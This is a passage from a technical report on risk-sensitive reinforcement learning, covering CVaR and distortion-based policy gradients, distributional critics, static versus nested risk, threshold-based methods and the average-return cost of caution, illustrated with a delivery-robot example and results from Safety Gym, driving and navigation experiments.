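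A very small α causes a different problem. At α = 0.02, a robot that takes each route half the time collides in more than 2% of its episodes, so the worst 2% are all collisions. Each returns −20, so the VaR is also −20, every weight is zero and the robot learns nothing. Luo and Delage point out that authors often overlook this vanishing gradient because they assume continuous rewards. They also list the better-known problem that the method uses only a fraction α of the data.

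The policies here also choose actions from the current state alone. The best policy for CVaR may need the total reward so far as well, though Tamar and colleagues' agents behaved sensibly without it.

### Two claims about the ranked update

The exact weight is a sum over all ranks above an episode, while the ranked update uses w′ at the episode's own rank, multiplied by the return minus a baseline. Markowitz and colleagues derive the ranked update from the exact weight using two claims, each with a proof in the paper's appendix. The first is that the many cross-episode terms in the initial formula, which multiply one episode's return by another's S, average to zero and only add noise. The second is that subtracting any fixed baseline from the returns introduces no bias, as in ordinary policy gradients.

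The initial formula is sound, because rearranging its terms gives Vijayan and Prashanth's estimator, apart from a term that averages to zero. The following check of the two claims on the robot is original to this report.

Suppose the cross-episode terms are gone, so that each episode in the worst 10% contributes S × (return − b), where b is the baseline. Collisions make up a quarter of those episodes and detours the other three quarters. The expected step towards the detour is

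0.25 × (−2) × (−20 − b) + 0.75 × 2 × (8 − b) = 22 − b.

| Calculation at α = 0.1 | Step towards the detour |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 14 |
| Worst 10%, no baseline (b = 0) | 22 |
| Worst 10%, b = 8.25, the average return | 13.75 |
| Worst 10%, b = 8, the VaR | 14 |

If both claims were right, every row would be 14. The dropped terms contribute −8, and the result changes whenever b changes.

The proof about cross-episode terms relies on the two episodes being independent draws from the policy, which is true only before sorting. After sorting, the formula pairs each episode with those ranked below it, which by definition went worse and so are not a typical sample of what the policy does. The robot takes the detour half the time, but detours make up 75% of its worst 10% of episodes, because their return of 8 is lower than the usual 10 in the hall. Over those worst episodes, S therefore averages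 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 2 = 1 instead of 0.

The proof about baselines has the same flaw, because it treats the rank weight as a fixed number for each episode and moves it outside the average. But an episode's rank depends on its return, which depends on what the agent did. A constant can be added to the complete weight A(x) without changing the average update, because S averages to zero over all episodes. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the derivative of an objective that is not a simple average over the policy is fixed only up to a constant shift. But subtracting b from the return inside the ranked update shifts each episode's weight by b times w′ at its rank, which differs from one episode to the next.

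Tamar and colleagues had already covered the case of CVaR. They write that the baseline in their formula "is specific" and equals the VaR. Without that baseline, an ordinary policy gradient applied to the worst episodes gives an estimate that stays wrong however many episodes one collects. They construct an example where the error is arbitrarily large. In the robot example, if longer trips lower every return by 30, the exact step is still 14, but the step without a baseline becomes −8 and sends the robot into the hall.

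The damage is smaller in practice because the full algorithm subtracts a learned value function. For a robot with a single decision to make, that function is the average return, so the 13.75 row applies. The value function also adjusts when all returns shift.

The ranked update matches the exact gradient less closely for Wang's measure, which Markowitz and colleagues used in most of their experiments. With η = 0.5 and the same half-and-half policy, the exact step is about 1.67, while the ranked update gives 2.75 with the average return as baseline and 7.41 without a baseline. All three point towards the detour, and a step of the right sign but the wrong size does little harm when there is only one parameter. But for η between about 0.10 and 0.15, the ranked update with the average as baseline points towards the detour while the exact gradient points towards the hall, so the two methods can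 settle on different policies.

An inexact update can also be useful. At α = 0.02, where the exact gradient is zero, the ranked update with the average as baseline gives a step of 56.5 towards the detour, because it compares collisions with ordinary episodes instead of with one another. The algorithm is best seen as ordinary policy gradient training in which bad episodes get more weight. Its experiments provide evidence about that training rule, but only indirect evidence about what maximising Wang's measure would do.

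### The Safety Gym experiments

Markowitz and colleagues tested the method in six Safety Gym environments, which combine two simulated robots, Point and Car, with three tasks: driving to a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of positions. The robot has 1,000 steps to complete its task as many times as it can. They always used the most cluttered level available, with obstacles that include vases, pillars and wrong buttons. Each batch had 30 episodes, and they trained every agent five times from different random seeds.

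In the unconstrained runs, Markowitz and colleagues fixed the reward's penalty for each adverse event at 0.075 in the goal tasks, 0.05 in the button tasks and 0.025 in the push tasks. The reward therefore counted all the harm in these runs, so they provide limited evidence about harm that a reward leaves out.

With η = 0.5, the agents earned more total reward and had fewer adverse events than PPO in five of the six environments. In the same five, they also beat Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that limits each policy change more strictly, on both measures. In the sixth environment, the milder setting η = 0.25 produced the same advantage. Training took on average 13% longer than with PPO in the unconstrained runs and 16% longer in the constrained ones. The paper attributes the extra time to sorting the episodes.

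For the constrained runs, Markowitz and colleagues set the limit at half the cost incurred by an agent trained without penalties. In every environment tested, CRiSP earned more positive reward at the same cost level than Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, with either PPO or TRPO updates, and FOCOPS, another method for learning under constraints. The researchers also tuned FOCOPS to make it more stable, which made it a stronger baseline.

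The new agents differ from PPO in both their rank weights and their modified clipping, so comparing them with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of reweighting. Markowitz and Staley later tested the clipping by itself. In Safety Gym it consistently beat PPO and matched or slightly beat TRPO, so some of the new agents' lead over PPO comes from the clipping. Within the clipping limits, the modified update equals PPO's multiplied by π_old/π_new. If a good action's probability has already risen from 0.50 to 0.55, the next push towards it is 9% weaker than PPO's. If a bad action's probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45, the next push away from it is 11% stronger.

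The same problem affects a pilot study on MT10, a benchmark of ten families of robot-arm tasks. Ranking episodes from all the tasks together, with η = 0.75, clearly beat PPO over three seeds, but Markowitz and Staley report a large gain over PPO on MT10 from the clipping alone.

Markowitz and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in three environments by keeping the clipping fixed and changing only the distortion function. They tested each of the five trained networks on 1,000 episodes with random action choice switched off. The table gives the average return, including penalties.

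| Environment | Trained on the average | Trained with η = −0.5 | Trained with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 15.6 | 11.0 | 17.9 |
| Car robot, buttons | 11.5 | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| Point robot, pushing | 4.1 | 3.2 | 9.3 |

The pessimistic agents outperformed the others by much more than the variation between seeds, which was at most 2.1 in their column. Agents trained on cumulative prospect theory did about as well as those trained on the average.

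These results are surprising if caution means giving up some average return to avoid bad outcomes. The agents trained to maximise average return earned less of it than other agents did, so they had stopped at policies well short of the best. The optimistic agents did worse than the pessimistic ones even on the measure they were trained to maximise, scoring 14.0 against 20.2 in the Point robot's goal task. Emphasising bad episodes seems to have helped the agents learn the task, whichever measure is used.

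Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris player with the CVaR gradient and found the expected trade-off. They gave bonus points for clearing several lines at once, so waiting for a big clearance could earn more points but was risky. At α = 0.05, the CVaR player did better in its worst 5% of games than a player trained to maximize the average score, but its own average was lower. It had learned to avoid deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn many points if the right piece arrives and otherwise make the stack dangerously high. Both players started from the same partly trained policy and trained until they had roughly converged, whereas the standard agents in Safety Gym apparently still had plenty to learn when training ended.

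### Why pessimism helped the agents learn

Markowitz and colleagues think the main benefit is exploration. A policy gradient makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. Bad episodes contain more actions with negative advantages, so giving these episodes more weight makes the agent move away from failures faster than it moves towards successes. This keeps its behaviour varied, so it is less likely to settle early on a mediocre policy.

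Their example concerns a policy that picks each control value from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For an action a with advantage A, the update to σ is

(1/σ) × ((a − μ)²/σ² − 1) × A.

The middle factor is negative whenever the action a lies within one standard deviation of the mean, which is about 68% of the time. In ordinary training, actions near the mean come to have higher advantages, so σ shrinks and the agent becomes more predictable. If most of the weight falls on negative advantages, the two minus signs cancel for actions near the mean, so σ shrinks more slowly or even grows.

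Consistent with this, the pessimistic agents kept a larger σ throughout training. Their policies were usually also more random after accounting for the robots' control limits, though this depended on how often the learned actions were near those limits.

Markowitz and colleagues acknowledge, however, that exploration can't be the full explanation. FOCOPS kept its policies more random than CRiSP's and still earned less reward. The researchers suggest that the ranking also helps by directing training to whatever the agent currently does worst. Once the agent learns to handle one kind of difficult layout, those episodes move up the ranking and another kind takes their place at the bottom. With optimistic weights, the agent instead keeps improving at what it already does well and neglects the rest.

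No one has tested either explanation directly. One test would be to give the risk-neutral agent a bonus for randomness until its policy was as varied as the pessimistic agent's, then see how much of the gap remained, but the paper reports no such run. In one of the paper's button tasks, adverse events became rarer as η rose, while total reward stayed about the same over a broad range around 0.5, until η was so high that the agent ignored its good episodes too much. Markowitz and colleagues advise starting at 0.5 and lowering η towards 0 if necessary.

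## Choosing actions by the lower part of a learned return distribution

Policy gradient methods weight an episode only after it has ended, and the weight applies to every action in it. An agent can also be cautious at each decision by learning the distribution of returns that follows each action, comparing the lower parts of these distributions, and taking the action whose bad outcomes are mildest.

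### Learning a distribution from single steps

Many ordinary algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate the average return that follows each action in each state. They can update these estimates before an episode ends because the Bellman equation sets the average return from the current state equal to the average of the next reward plus γ times the average return from the next state. After every step, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it has just received and its discounted estimate for the next state.

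The same idea works for whole distributions. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe the distributional Bellman equation, which in simplified notation is

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′).

Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, R is the next reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The sign =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for the trip from its depot to the hall entrance, and the return from the entrance is 11 with probability 0.95 and −19 with probability 0.05. With γ = 1, the return from the depot is 10 or −20 with the same probabilities.

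For a fixed policy, only one set of return distributions satisfies the equation. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on this result. Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeated updates bring any initial guess closer to those distributions. This guarantee no longer holds once the agent chooses its own actions, even if it picks the action with the highest average return. If the detour returned 8.5, the same as the hall's average, the agent could keep changing routes. Its learned distribution would then switch between a certain return of 8.5 and a mixture of 10 and −20, while the average stayed the same.

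### Three ways to store the distribution

Bellemare and colleagues' agent, C51, uses a fixed grid of 51 evenly spaced returns, and its network outputs a probability for each. To build a learning target, the agent multiplies the next state's grid returns by γ, adds the reward, and splits the probability of each result between the two nearest grid points. With points 10 apart, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0, a return of 10 from the next state becomes 9, so 90% of its probability goes to the point at 10 and the rest to the point at 0. The agent assigns results beyond either end of the grid to the nearest endpoint. If the grid stopped at −20, a collision with a return of −2,000 would count as −20, and a risk measure applied afterwards could not tell the two apart.

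QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues published later in 2017, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It keeps N estimates for each action, at the levels τ = (i − 0.5)/N, and each estimate should end up with a fraction τ of the outcomes below it. Quantile regression achieves this with a lopsided loss. If θ is the estimate and y is a target, the loss is

τ(y − θ) if y is above θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − y) if y is below it.

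At τ = 0.1, an estimate that is too high by one point costs nine times as much as one that is too low by one point. Each target above the estimate therefore pulls it up with strength τ, and each target below pushes it down with strength 1 − τ. If a fraction f of the targets lie below, the average movement is τ − f, times the step size. (Programs usually make the loss quadratic for small errors, so that the updates shrink near the target.)

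Suppose the robot keeps 20 estimates for the trip from the depot, all currently 0. At the hall entrance, one estimate is −19 and the other nineteen are 11. After subtracting the cost of 1, one target is −20 and nineteen are 10, so f is 0.05. With a step size of 1, the lowest estimate, at τ = 0.025, moves down to −0.025. The next, at τ = 0.075, moves up to 0.025, and the highest moves up to 0.925. If the robot repeats the update, the lowest estimate eventually settles at −20 and the others at 10. The average of all 20 is then 8.5, the hall's true average, and the average of the lowest two is −5, its true CVaR at α = 0.1.

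With only five estimates, the lowest level would be 0.1, so all five would settle at 10 and the learned distribution would omit the collision. An agent that needs to avoid rare disasters therefore needs closely spaced estimates at the bottom of the distribution.

The network in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* takes a quantile level τ as an input and outputs the return at that level, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of levels. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent samples levels between 0 and 0.1 and averages the network's outputs.

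With any of the three, a cautious agent scores each action by its CVaR or another risk measure instead of its average return. The reward and the form of the loss don't change. Théate and Ernst point out that the new rule picks both the actions the agent takes and the next action A′ in the learning target. The agent therefore learns the distribution of returns under its own cautious behaviour. Their rule scores an action by a weighted sum of its average return and a tail measure such as CVaR. They ultimately want the highest average return subject to a limit on the probability of a return below some minimum, and they acknowledge that their rule is not exactly equivalent to that.

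### Driving with a cautious critic

Scoring every action is impossible when the action is a continuous quantity such as acceleration. Actor-critic methods split the work between two networks. The critic learns the returns, and the actor learns a policy that the critic scores highly. In an early cautious version, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a critic that outputs only a mean and a variance for each action and treats the return as a bell curve. The training loss adds the squared difference between the predicted and target means to the squared difference between the standard deviations. CVaR then has a formula that needs no sampling:

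CVaR = mean − standard deviation × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.755.

The paper prints the multiplier as φ(α)/Φ(α), which is a different quantity. It falls only from 0.80 at α = 0 to 0.29 at α = 1, corresponding to true risk levels between 0.5 and 0.84. If the code used the printed formula, the agents were much less cautious than labeled.

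A bell curve also can't distinguish a rare disaster from a rare bonus. The loading bay from the discussion of prospect theory returns 6 in most episodes and 36 in one out of twenty, and it has the same standard deviation as the hall. At α = 0.1, the bell curve gives a CVaR of about −3 for the hall and about −4 for the loading bay. An agent that used it would therefore prefer the hall, even though the true CVaR is −5 for the hall and 6 for the loading bay.

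Tang and colleagues give α to both networks as an input, draw a new α at the start of each training episode, and keep it until the episode ends. One trained policy can then drive cautiously or boldly depending on α. They tested it in simulation on an unprotected left turn and a highway merge, where other cars randomly yield, ignore the agent or speed up. A collision returns −50, a completed manoeuvre between 10 and 60 depending on how long it takes, and an uncompleted one 0. They had first tried raising the collision penalty to as much as 1,000, but those agents often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

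After training, the agents faced faster and denser traffic than they had met before. In the left turn, the policies with α = 0.02 and α = 0.1 had no collisions and completed every turn in 100 trials per setting, while PPO collided in 15 to 49% of trials. The merge results were different, and the table gives ranges over six altered traffic settings.

| Driver in the merge | Collisions | Completed merges |
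|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG (risk-neutral) | 1–5% | 95–99% |
| PPO (risk-neutral) | 24–40% | 59–76% |

In the altered merge, the most cautious policy avoided collisions mainly by failing to merge, although it had completed every merge in its training traffic. Tang and colleagues nonetheless write that their cautious policies kept success rates high. A small α can justify not merging. If the agent estimates that 2% of merges end in a collision, merging has a CVaR of −50 at α = 0.02, while waiting forever returns 0. The cautious policies therefore had the same problem as the agents with the inflated penalty.

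The α = 1 results also cast doubt on the comparison between risk levels. At α = 1 the method should match ordinary training to maximize average return, but in the familiar left-turn traffic this policy collided in 15% of trials, while DDPG, the algorithm it extends, had no collisions. The shared network may be badly trained for α near 1, which could explain some of the benefit of lowering α.

Even so, the trend carried over to CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, without further training. In the left turn, collisions rose from 0% at α = 0.2 to 42% at α = 1. In the merge, they rose from 2% to 24%. The cautious policy still completed 83% of its merge attempts.

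### One policy for many risk levels

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) replaced the bell curve with quantile regression and applied the idea to a wheeled robot that follows waypoints around obstacles. They built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the return. They trained their agents in 500 simulated environments and tested them in 50 new ones, with 10 episodes in each. The robot's sensors covered either a narrow field in front of it or a few sparse directions all round. Each collision subtracted 10 points from the reward.

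| Agent | Collisions per episode, narrow view | Reward, narrow view | Collisions per episode, sparse view | Reward, sparse view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.76 | 476.7 | 1.62 | 491.8 |
| Risk-neutral, collision penalty doubled | 1.58 | 488.2 | 0.81 | 506.1 |
| Risk-conditioned, α = 1 | 1.15 | 458.8 | 0.55 | 505.2 |
| Risk-conditioned, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451.3 | 0.29 | 512.0 |
| Risk-conditioned, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 403.9 | 0.19 | 487.8 |
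| Risk-conditioned, power law | 0.48 | 511.7 | 0.17 | 479.0 |

Setting α = 0.25 cut collisions by well over half compared with SAC. More than half of that reduction already appears at α = 1, where the agent isn't cautious, so it must come from learning distributions or from training one network on many risk levels. The rest depends on α. The power-law agent, which had the fewest collisions, uses the distortion function w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^2.5. In the hall, this function would give a collision a weight of 0.12, about as much as Wang's measure with η = 0.5. Unlike CVaR, it always gives good outcomes some weight.

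The agent in the second row uses one risk-neutral policy trained for a range of collision penalties, which allows a direct comparison with changing the reward. Doubling the normal penalty reduced its collisions from 1.60 to 1.58 with the narrow view and from 1.23 to 0.81 with the sparse one. Lowering α from 1 to 0.25 reduced collisions by a larger proportion with both views. Choi and colleagues conclude that distributional, risk-aware methods can be more effective than simply raising the penalty, though they tried nothing above double. The spreads they report are between episodes and don't show how much the results would change with a second training run.

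During training, drawing a new risk level each time the algorithm reused a stored experience led to fewer collisions than keeping the level under which the robot had collected that experience.

Choi and colleagues then tested the agents on a real robot, running each one once in each direction along a 53.7-metre office course. The SAC agent had three collisions on the way out and two on the way back. The risk-conditioned agent had none at α = 0.25 and one in total at α = 0.75. A distributional agent trained only for α = 0.25 also had none, but it took 141 and 128 seconds, compared with 107 and 114 for the risk-conditioned agent.

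### A plan that the agent abandons

All these agents apply the risk measure afresh in every state, as if the episode began there. Suppose nine out of ten orders go to the room next door and always return 10. The tenth has to cross the building, by the hall or by the detour, and the robot learns which kind of order it has only after loading the parcel. At α = 0.1, there are two plans for the far orders:

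- With the detour, one episode in ten returns 8 and the rest return 10. The worst tenth consists of the detours, so CVaR is 8.
- With the hall, 0.5% of episodes return −20 and the rest return 10. CVaR is (0.005 × (−20) + 0.095 × 10)/0.1 = 8.5.

Before loading, the hall is the better plan. When a far order comes up, the agent compares the return distributions from its current state. The hall has a CVaR of −5 and the detour has a CVaR of 8, so the agent takes the detour. It abandons the plan that was best at the start, even though that plan already allowed for far orders. Because the agent does this every time a far order comes up, its CVaR over whole episodes is 8 instead of 8.5.

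The loss is small here but can be much larger. Suppose that near orders still return 10 but one order in five is far. For a far order, the robot can either take a route that returns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, or give up and receive 1 for certain. An agent with α = 0.1 gives up when it reaches this choice, because the worst 10% of attempts all return 0. Its CVaR over whole episodes is then 1. Always trying the route would raise this to 6, because only 4% of episodes would return 0 and the rest of the worst 10% would return 10. This example is adapted from one in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022), which used the original to show that such agents can miss the best policy even when it is a simple rule that depends only on the current state.

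### Static and nested risk

*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes two ways to assess risk over several steps. Static risk applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested risk, also called dynamic risk, applies it at every step to the next reward plus the already risk-adjusted value of the next state. A plan that optimises nested risk remains optimal at later steps, and nested risk has a Bellman equation that the agent can learn from. Static risk is easier to interpret because it describes whole episodes, which are what an owner would see.

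Nested and static CVaR can differ widely. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.1, the plan to use the hall for far orders is worth −5 once the robot has a far order. Before loading, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of far orders, so the whole plan is also worth −5. Its static CVaR at the same α is 8.5. Nested CVaR takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth, which here equals static CVaR at α = 0.01. Over many steps, this compounding can make the agent far more cautious than the designer intended.

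Nested CVaR can also understate the risk of a whole episode. Suppose a coin toss leads to either a sure return of 0 or a gamble that returns −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.5 the gamble has a CVaR of 0, the same as the sure return, so the nested value is 0. Over whole episodes, the return is −10 with probability 0.125 and 0 with probability 0.5, so the static CVaR is −2.5.

An agent that applies CVaR to its learned distributions optimises neither static nor nested risk. The far order showed the conflict with static risk. To see the conflict with nested risk, suppose the detour is closed and the robot may decline an order before loading it, for a sure return of 5. Under the nested measure, accepting is worth −5, so the robot should decline. The agent instead calculates a CVaR of 8.5 from its learned distribution for the whole episode, and accepts. Lim and Malik use two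 counterexamples of this kind to prove that the usual rule need not converge to the best policy under either definition.

In the driving and navigation experiments, α is best understood as a setting for how cautious the agent is. Lowering it reduced collisions, but a policy set to α = 0.25 doesn't necessarily have the highest average return over its worst quarter of episodes.

### Keeping track of what is left to earn

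Bäuerle and Ott had published a fix in 2011 that uses the threshold c in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed c, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall below c at the end of the episode. The agent can do this if its state includes the amount it still has to earn. After each reward r, this amount changes from c to (c − r)/γ.

With γ = 1, a robot facing a far order would choose as follows:

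| Remaining threshold | Average shortfall, hall | Average shortfall, detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2 | Hall |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0 | Detour |
| −20 | 0 | 0 | Either |

If the robot starts with a threshold of 10, it now sticks to the hall when it gets a far order. But if it has already earned 2 points in the same episode, it needs only 8 more, and the detour is safer because it guarantees exactly 8. If it has earned 30, even a collision can't take it below the threshold.

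The starting threshold still has to be chosen. Lim and Malik describe an iterative procedure, based on Bäuerle and Ott's work, that finds the best policy for the current threshold, sets the threshold to that policy's VaR, and repeats. This procedure can get stuck. If every order is a far one and the threshold starts at 10, the best route is the hall, whose VaR at α = 0.1 is also 10, so the procedure never reaches the threshold of 8 that leads to the detour. A program therefore needs to search over starting thresholds.

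Including a continuous number in the state also creates a lot of work, because the agent may have to repeat the same experience under many thresholds. Lim and Malik propose reducing this work by keeping only one return distribution per state and action. The agent picks its first action by CVaR and takes the VaR of that action's return distribution as its threshold. From then on, it picks the action with the smallest average shortfall below the remaining threshold. Lim and Malik prove that the best policy's return distributions are consistent with this rule under certain conditions, including that the best policy is unique and depends only on the original state. They leave open whether learning always converges to these distributions, though it did in their simple test problems. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* criticises the method for lacking a convergence proof,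 applying only to CVaR, and taking its threshold from a learned distribution that may be inaccurate.

### A flawed shortcut over risk levels

Another approach adds the current risk level to the state instead of the remaining threshold. It builds on the opponent who may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Before the robot loads a parcel, an opponent with α = 0.1 can raise the chance of a far order from 10% to 100%. This uses the full factor of 10, so the opponent can't also make collisions more likely. After a far order, the robot should therefore judge the hall at a risk level of 1, by its plain average of 8.5, and cross it. The risk level is easier to handle than a threshold with no natural limits because it always lies between 0 and 1.

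Chow and colleagues proposed this method for choosing policies in 2015, and many later papers adopted it. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues showed that it can fail no matter how finely a program divides the range of risk levels. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it always gets 10.

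If the agent plans to gamble, its CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. If it plans to take the sure 0, its CVaR is 0. This is the best CVaR it can achieve, but the decomposition gives 4.

The decomposition goes wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the opponent has divided the weight between the two states, whereas CVaR's opponent moves after the agent has committed to a policy. When the opponent puts nearly all the weight on the first state, the agent plans to gamble, because its risk level there is then close to 1 and the gamble averages 40. When the opponent puts less weight there, the agent plans to take the sure 0, but a real policy can't do both. The opponent does best by putting a weight of 0.6 on the first state. The decomposition then values both actions at 4, so it doesn't show that one of them leads to a CVaR of −14.

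According to Hau and colleagues, the mistake persisted for so long because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only when a program uses it to choose a policy. Published applications of the decomposition include motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar decomposition works for VaR. The mistake does not affect methods that add the accumulated reward to the state.

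### A reward for reducing the shortfall

The threshold method has its own technical problems. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, when it incurs the shortfall. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that, over an unlimited horizon, the corresponding update is reliable only for a narrow class of starting values. If a program starts with all values at zero, as many do, the update leaves them at zero and the agent learns nothing.

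Their alternative pays the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. If c is the remaining threshold and r is the ordinary reward, the new reward is

c₊ − (c − r)₊,

where the subscript means that negative numbers count as zero. With 10 left to earn, a reward of 4 counts in full. With 3 left, it counts as 3. Once the agent is 2 points above its threshold, further gains count for nothing, but a loss of 5 counts as −3.

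With γ = 1, these rewards add up over an episode to the starting threshold minus the final shortfall. For a robot with only far orders and a starting threshold of 8, they average 6.6 in the hall and 8 on the detour, so even a learner that maximises a plain average takes the detour. With a threshold of 10, they average 8.5 in the hall and 8 on the detour, so the learner takes the hall. A final search scores each starting threshold by subtracting the average shortfall divided by α. The threshold of 8 scores 8 and the threshold of 10 scores −5, so the search selects the threshold of 8, and the robot takes the detour.

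Muni and colleagues prove that, with discounting, repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point. Their programs round the threshold to a grid, which causes an error in CVaR of at most the grid spacing times γ/(1 − γ), divided by α. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, that is 900 times the spacing, so an extremely cautious agent needs a very fine grid. In their version of Q-learning, the agent doesn't have to repeat an experience for each threshold. Once it has observed a reward, it can calculate how every possible threshold would have changed and update the values for all of them from the same step.

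One experiment tested the method on a small grid map where a robot has to reach a goal while its moves sometimes go astray. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and entering a crater carries a penalty of 10. The experiment used 5,000 threshold values, 10 random seeds, and 10,000 episodes to measure each policy. One training run covers every risk level, because the designer sets α only in the final search. At small α, the cautious policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy and entered fewer craters because they took a longer route. Q-learning's results closely matched those of a version that knew the map's probabilities, except at α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes. Because the return discounts later penalties, a crater near the end of the trip counted for less than one near the start.

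These experiments use a table with a separate entry for every combination of location, threshold and action. Muni and colleagues expect neural networks to handle the threshold directly but haven't yet shown this.

Skalse and Abate's proof still holds, because it covers only rewards that depend on just the current state and action. The new reward also depends on the remaining threshold, so at the same junction it can favour the hall when the robot has 10 left to earn and the detour when it has 8 left. A program calculates the new reward from the old one, so it omits any harm that the old one omits.

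## What caution costs in average performance, data and usefulness

Taking the detour lowers the robot's average return by half a point per delivery. A policy chosen for its CVaR can match the average return of the risk-neutral optimum but never beat it, because the risk-neutral optimum is by definition the policy with the highest average return. Muni and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small chance of a collision, whereas a more cautious car loses some of that time saving.

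### The frontier between average and tail

Two routes are too few to show how the average return lost to caution changes, so suppose the robot can also cross the hall slowly. A slow crossing returns 9 without a collision and −21 with one, and only 2% of slow crossings end in a collision. The average return is 8.4, and the CVaR is 9 − 0.6/α for any α of at least 0.02.

| Policy | Has the best CVaR when α is | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
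|---|---|---|---|
| Hall at full speed | above 0.9 | 8.5 | −20 |
| Hall slowly | between 0.6 and 0.9 | 8.4 | −3 |
| Detour | below 0.6 | 8 | 8 |

None of these policies beats another on both average return and the worst episodes, so they form a frontier. Slowing down lowers average return by 0.1 points and improves the worst 5% of episodes by 17 points. Switching from slowing down to the detour lowers the average by another 0.4 points and improves the worst 5% by another 11, so each point of improvement sacrifices about six times as much average return as before. An owner who compared only the two extremes would miss the policy that improves the worst episodes with the least loss of average return per point.

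The average return can rise as α falls. Suppose an agent must choose between two policies. The first returns 3 in a tenth of episodes and 6 otherwise, while the second returns 4.9 or 8 with equal probability. The first has the better CVaR at α = 0.5 (5.4 against 4.9), but the second has the better CVaR at α = 0.1 (4.9 against 3). Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore raises the average return of the chosen policy from 5.7 to 6.45. The only general guarantee is that no α gives a higher average than α = 1.

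This guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy for each objective. A risk-neutral robot that wanders about and loses 2 points on every trip through the hall averages 6.5, and a cautious robot that has learned the detour does better both on average and in the tail. Something similar probably explains the pessimistic agents' gains in Safety Gym. To measure how much caution lowers average performance, researchers need a risk-neutral agent that has found the best policy for its objective.

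### Blindness to success

Caution also requires more data. With α = 0.05, a program that runs 100 episodes uses the five worst to estimate the CVaR gradient. The best of those five serves as the estimate of VaR, which gives it zero weight, so only four contribute to the gradient. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/α, which is 20 here.

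The episodes the program throws away are the ones in which the agent did well. Suppose a new robot usually gets lost and earns 0, but earns 8 when it happens to follow the detour to the end. At α = 0.05, its CVaR is 0 until it succeeds in more than 95% of episodes. A robot that succeeds 94% of the time scores the same as one that never succeeds, so training on CVaR doesn't reinforce its successes.

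Greenberg and colleagues call this problem "blindness to success". They call the flat stretch of the return distribution a tail barrier, and they prove that under certain conditions it traps the standard method at a local optimum. Larger batches make this worse. If the robot gets lost in 10% of episodes, a batch of 100 produces a non-zero gradient only when it contains fewer than five failures, which happens about 2.4% of the time. A batch of 400 must contain fewer than twenty, which happens well under 0.1% of the time.

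Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a soft risk schedule, which starts training with a high α, so that good episodes count, and gradually lowers it to the target. On its own, this schedule could lead the robot into the trap described earlier, where it has already settled on the hall by the time α is low, and the CVaR gradient keeps it there.

The second part is meant to preserve caution while α is still high. The program varies the agent's training conditions, notes which ones led to low returns, and draws similar conditions more often in later batches. This applies the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events. For the robot, a simulator could make people step out of doorways so often that half of all hall crossings end in a collision, which matches the odds set by CVaR's imaginary opponent at α = 0.1. The detour then has the better plain average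 return, so the robot can learn to avoid the hall from every episode in the batch.

One test environment was a maze where the short route to the goal passes a guard who may demand a random payment, and a longer route avoids the guard. Greenberg and colleagues used α = 0.05 and batches of 400 episodes, so the tail contains the 20 worst episodes of each batch.

| Agent in the guarded maze | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
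|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

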